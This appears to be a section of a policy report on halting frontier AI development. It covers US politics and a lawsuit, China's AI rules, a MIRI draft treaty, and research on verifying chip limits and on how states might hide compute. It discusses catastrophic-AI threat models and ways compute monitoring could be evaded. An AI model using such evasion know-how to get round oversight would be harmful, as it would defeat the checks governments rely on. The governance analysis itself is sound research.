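In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. In the view of the newsletter Transformer, AI had decided few contests outside local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump can veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. The campaign issues also lead more naturally to rules about data centres and chatbots than to a ban on research.

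Public Citizen and other nonprofits want to go much further. On 12 November they asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, an insurance news site, the lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won, the order would be closer to a ban on development than anything the federal government did in 2026. But it would apply to only five companies, and a judge would have to issue it even though no legislature has voted to stop this work.

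### China promotes and controls

China has promoted AI and restricted it at the same time. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, such as requests for material that undermines the state. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions, so a developer can't pass by making a model that refuses everything.

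The registration rules don't cover AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so research can move faster than public release.

The government also pays for AI and pushes people to use it. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

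China also restricts what leaves the country. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to export some recommendation algorithms, which gave the government a say in the sale of TikTok's American business. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, broke export rules. Yet Chinese companies give away some of the world's best open-weight models, so the government seems more worried about losing people and companies than about foreigners using finished models.

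In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, an insecure ruler can only adopt an innovation or block it. China's leaders are instead adopting AI while trying to remove the parts that might weaken them.

### How one government can do both

A security agency has reasons both to speed up its own use of AI and to slow down other people's. Suppose the NSA will get a new hacking model in July and foreign agencies will get an equally good one the following January, giving the NSA a six-month lead. It can extend that lead to eight months by getting its model in May or by delaying the foreign agencies' model until March. Halting American development would give the NSA no such advantage, and foreign agencies that kept working might get the model first.

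This explains why the government could demand faster adoption on 5 June and cut off foreign users on 12 June. It doesn't explain why the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping its best models from Britain, a contrast that the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out. Selling the chips makes it easier for China to catch up.

The sales make more sense if different officials want different things. The Pentagon wants AI that it can use as it likes, and the NSA wants to be the first to know about dangerous abilities. Some of Trump's economic advisers want American companies to sell as much as possible abroad. The Treasury also gains, because Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. When these officials disagree, the policy may depend on which of them spoke to the president last.

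### A state that depends on the companies

The government may have little choice about letting AI companies continue, because the companies are ahead of it. During the Manhattan Project, it paid nearly everyone who knew how to build the bomb, but in 2026 it had to order its own agencies to catch up with the public. An agency that relies on a company's next model to find flaws in foreign networks, or to fix flaws in its own, will not want the company to stop developing that model.

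The government's dependence on the AI industry doesn't protect every company in it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If two companies have equally good models, the government can punish one and buy from the other. A company with a three-month lead can't count on being indispensable for long. Anthropic had such a lead with Mythos in April, when the NSA used the model despite the Pentagon's ban, but OpenAI had reportedly caught up by late June.

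The government is also trying to become less dependent on AI companies. NSPM-11 calls for several suppliers, secure computing centres for the most advanced AI, and a reserve of outside experts. It lets agencies develop their own AI when commercial products don't meet their needs. If agencies ever built models as good as the companies' models, the government would lose much less by restricting the companies. The government already had its own nuclear reactors when Congress barred private companies from owning any, a ban that lasted until 1954.

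## Could states still stop AI development if they agreed to?

A government that wants powerful AI for itself might still give up the most dangerous kind if its rivals did the same. In the game between two states, each can safely hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. An agreement could give them that confidence if they could check that everyone was obeying it. Most proposals start with computer chips because, unlike ideas and software, they are not easy to copy.

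### Where the chips are

Making advanced AI chips depends on TSMC, ASML and a fast type of memory made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Huawei, which relies on a separate supply chain, accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

A few companies also own most of the chips already in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's total computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because the chips alone need about 100 megawatts.

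But governments don't know where all the other chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and 4% of the world's.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty to halt the development of AI much more intelligent than people. The halt could last for decades. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants the halt because it expects such AI to cause human extinction. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign.

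Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, each of which could veto its decisions. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to take part.

The treaty would first ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10^24 limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but could not train any of them for more than another 10^23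 operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

Countries would then have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would check that the declared chips were running existing models and not training large new ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

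Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy them.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

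To catch violations, countries would share intelligence, offer asylum to whistleblowers and open suspected sites to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year per country. Punishments would start with sanctions, but the treaty would allow sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to disable its large clusters or give up control of them.

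A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China must both approve each short-notice inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Both would still have their intelligence agencies, and a refusal would look suspicious, but inspectors inside the building could learn more.

Other proposals are milder or less detailed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would require audits above a threshold of computing power and let a network of government safety institutes pause development if they found unacceptable risks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. Both plans still depend on governments knowing who has large numbers of chips.

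### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped write the MIRI treaty, lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement unworkable before governments want one. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Monitoring of chips becomes unreliable |
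| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new ways of building AI | Training no longer needs large sites; limits on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

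These ratings are judgements, but the pattern makes sense. A new government can accept inspections that the last one refused, but it can't make researchers forget an algorithm.

Dangerous models are hard to control because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. A developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, while a user might need only a few to run it. Training also leaves many copies of the model on different machines. Even if a company deleted them all, it could not prove to a rival government that it had done so.

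Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help people build a more dangerous successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of this. More capable models, including Mythos, have appeared since. If that judgement no longer holds, an agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and cover many more computers.

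### How fast a ceiling goes out of date

Barnett cites estimates that the amount of computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If an ability needs 10,000 chips today and the amount falls r times a year, the number of years until it needs only N chips is

log(10,000/N) / log r.

| Chips needed | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 10 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
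|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | 5.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

These figures are based on constant chip performance and training time. But the performance of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that continued, then at the slowest rate the number of chips needed for the ability would fall to 100 after about 2.9 years instead of 4.2.

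The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar rate, derived from falling prices, for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. A different way of averaging the same data gave 16. MIRI wants a halt, which is a reason to compare its figures with someone else's. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and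 thought better training data might explain much of the progress.

The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable, because better algorithms seem to help small training runs less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. A ceiling that kept runs small might therefore also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. But the proposed ceiling is 100 million times larger than 10^16 operations, so this result doesn't show how much the ceiling would slow that progress.

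At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a training run at the proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations could achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. At the fastest rate, it could do so in about ten months. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to avoid having to monitor ever smaller clusters, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

Better algorithms also make open-weight models harder to control. When training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips, officials have to watch a limited number of large companies and governments. If it took only 100, many universities and small firms could train such a model, and any of them could put it online. Developers could also make models already online more capable by finding better ways to train them further, so the limit of 10^23 operations on further training would go out of date,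 just as the main ceiling would.

### Could states catch a cheat?

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments' willingness to sign an agreement may depend on whether they can verify that others are complying. It examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But Scher was one of its many authors, so it isn't fully independent of MIRI.

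Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a more independent assessment. Most of them work at RAND, an American research organisation. They describe six methods of checking:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
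- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that the first three methods need much more research before they would work against a determined cheat. The other three need less preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be. They considered only rules on thousands of chips running for months, so their cautious optimism gives little support to a limit of 16 chips.

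*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments could start physical inspections now, but that inspections take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found that outsiders could mostly detect undeclared sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was actively hiding them. If a state was hiding sites, outsiders couldn't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

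At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would pass the ceiling of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, though the resulting model might be no better than those that already exist. A run of 10^27 operations would take about three years on 10,000 H100s and about four months on 100,000. A small secret project would therefore be slow to surpass today's best models through computing power alone. Better algorithms could make it much faster, so limits on hardware and limits on research depend on each other.

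Military sites may be the hardest to check. The MIRI treaty doesn't exempt them, but it allows less intrusive inspections of sensitive places. Barnett admits that a state might refuse to open a secret site even if it had no forbidden AI project there, and its rivals would then have no way to be sure. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors mostly had to count weapons, while an AI inspector would have to learn what a military computer was doing, which would reveal much more. The Soviet Union also signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it for years.

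### Enforcement and state power

Critics of a global halt fear the powers that governments would need to enforce it. Uranium has few large-scale uses, so governments can control it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so officials might have to monitor what people do with them. Whoever enforced the halt would also control a resource on which much of the economy depends, and could use that control to stay in power.

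Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they argue that the current course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent AI. That comparison won't persuade anyone who doubts such an AI is coming. Baker and colleagues suggest more practical protections, such as monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

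Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reply that such powers are ordinary. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. They say that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that banning one more technology would add little to the power of the state. They also argue that a ban today wouldn't need to be very intrusive, because advanced AI takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity.

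This reply is convincing for large data centres, since a few companies own most of them and governments already inspect factories and power stations. It is less convincing for research. The MIRI treaty would forbid even teaching or publishing prohibited work, which in the United States would raise the free-speech question that the hydrogen-bomb case left open. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026; contact author Scher) doesn't take a position on where to draw the line between permitted and restricted research. Until someone draws it, researchers can't know which of their projects would become illegal.

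The reply also gets weaker with time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if research continues, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, even if it worked. If limits on research failed, governments would have to choose between this surveillance and giving up the ban.

### Lost benefits and doubts about the danger

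A halt would also deprive people of any benefits the next models might have brought. Yudkowsky and Soares respond on the If Anyone Builds It website that people could keep today's chatbots and that a halt could include exceptions for medical AI. They think governments already regulate medicines, housing and nuclear power too much, and suggest speeding up progress there instead. But researchers using a general model might find a treatment that they would miss with a specialised one. The proposed limits on chip research could also slow improvements in other electronics, because factories use some of the same processes to make both.

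People who think AI poses little danger have no reason to accept these burdens. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which they consider far too high. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower chance, and all these figures are opinions about something that has never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who say AI can't be stopped have failed to understand the danger. Some probably have, but others know the argument and think it is wrong.

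Barnett has a better answer for sceptics, because he asks governments only to keep the option of a halt. He recommends that they track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, fund better monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, but they would have some drawbacks. For example, steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips, as he suggests, would make the chips easier to find but leave those buyers more dependent on the few companies that already own most of them.
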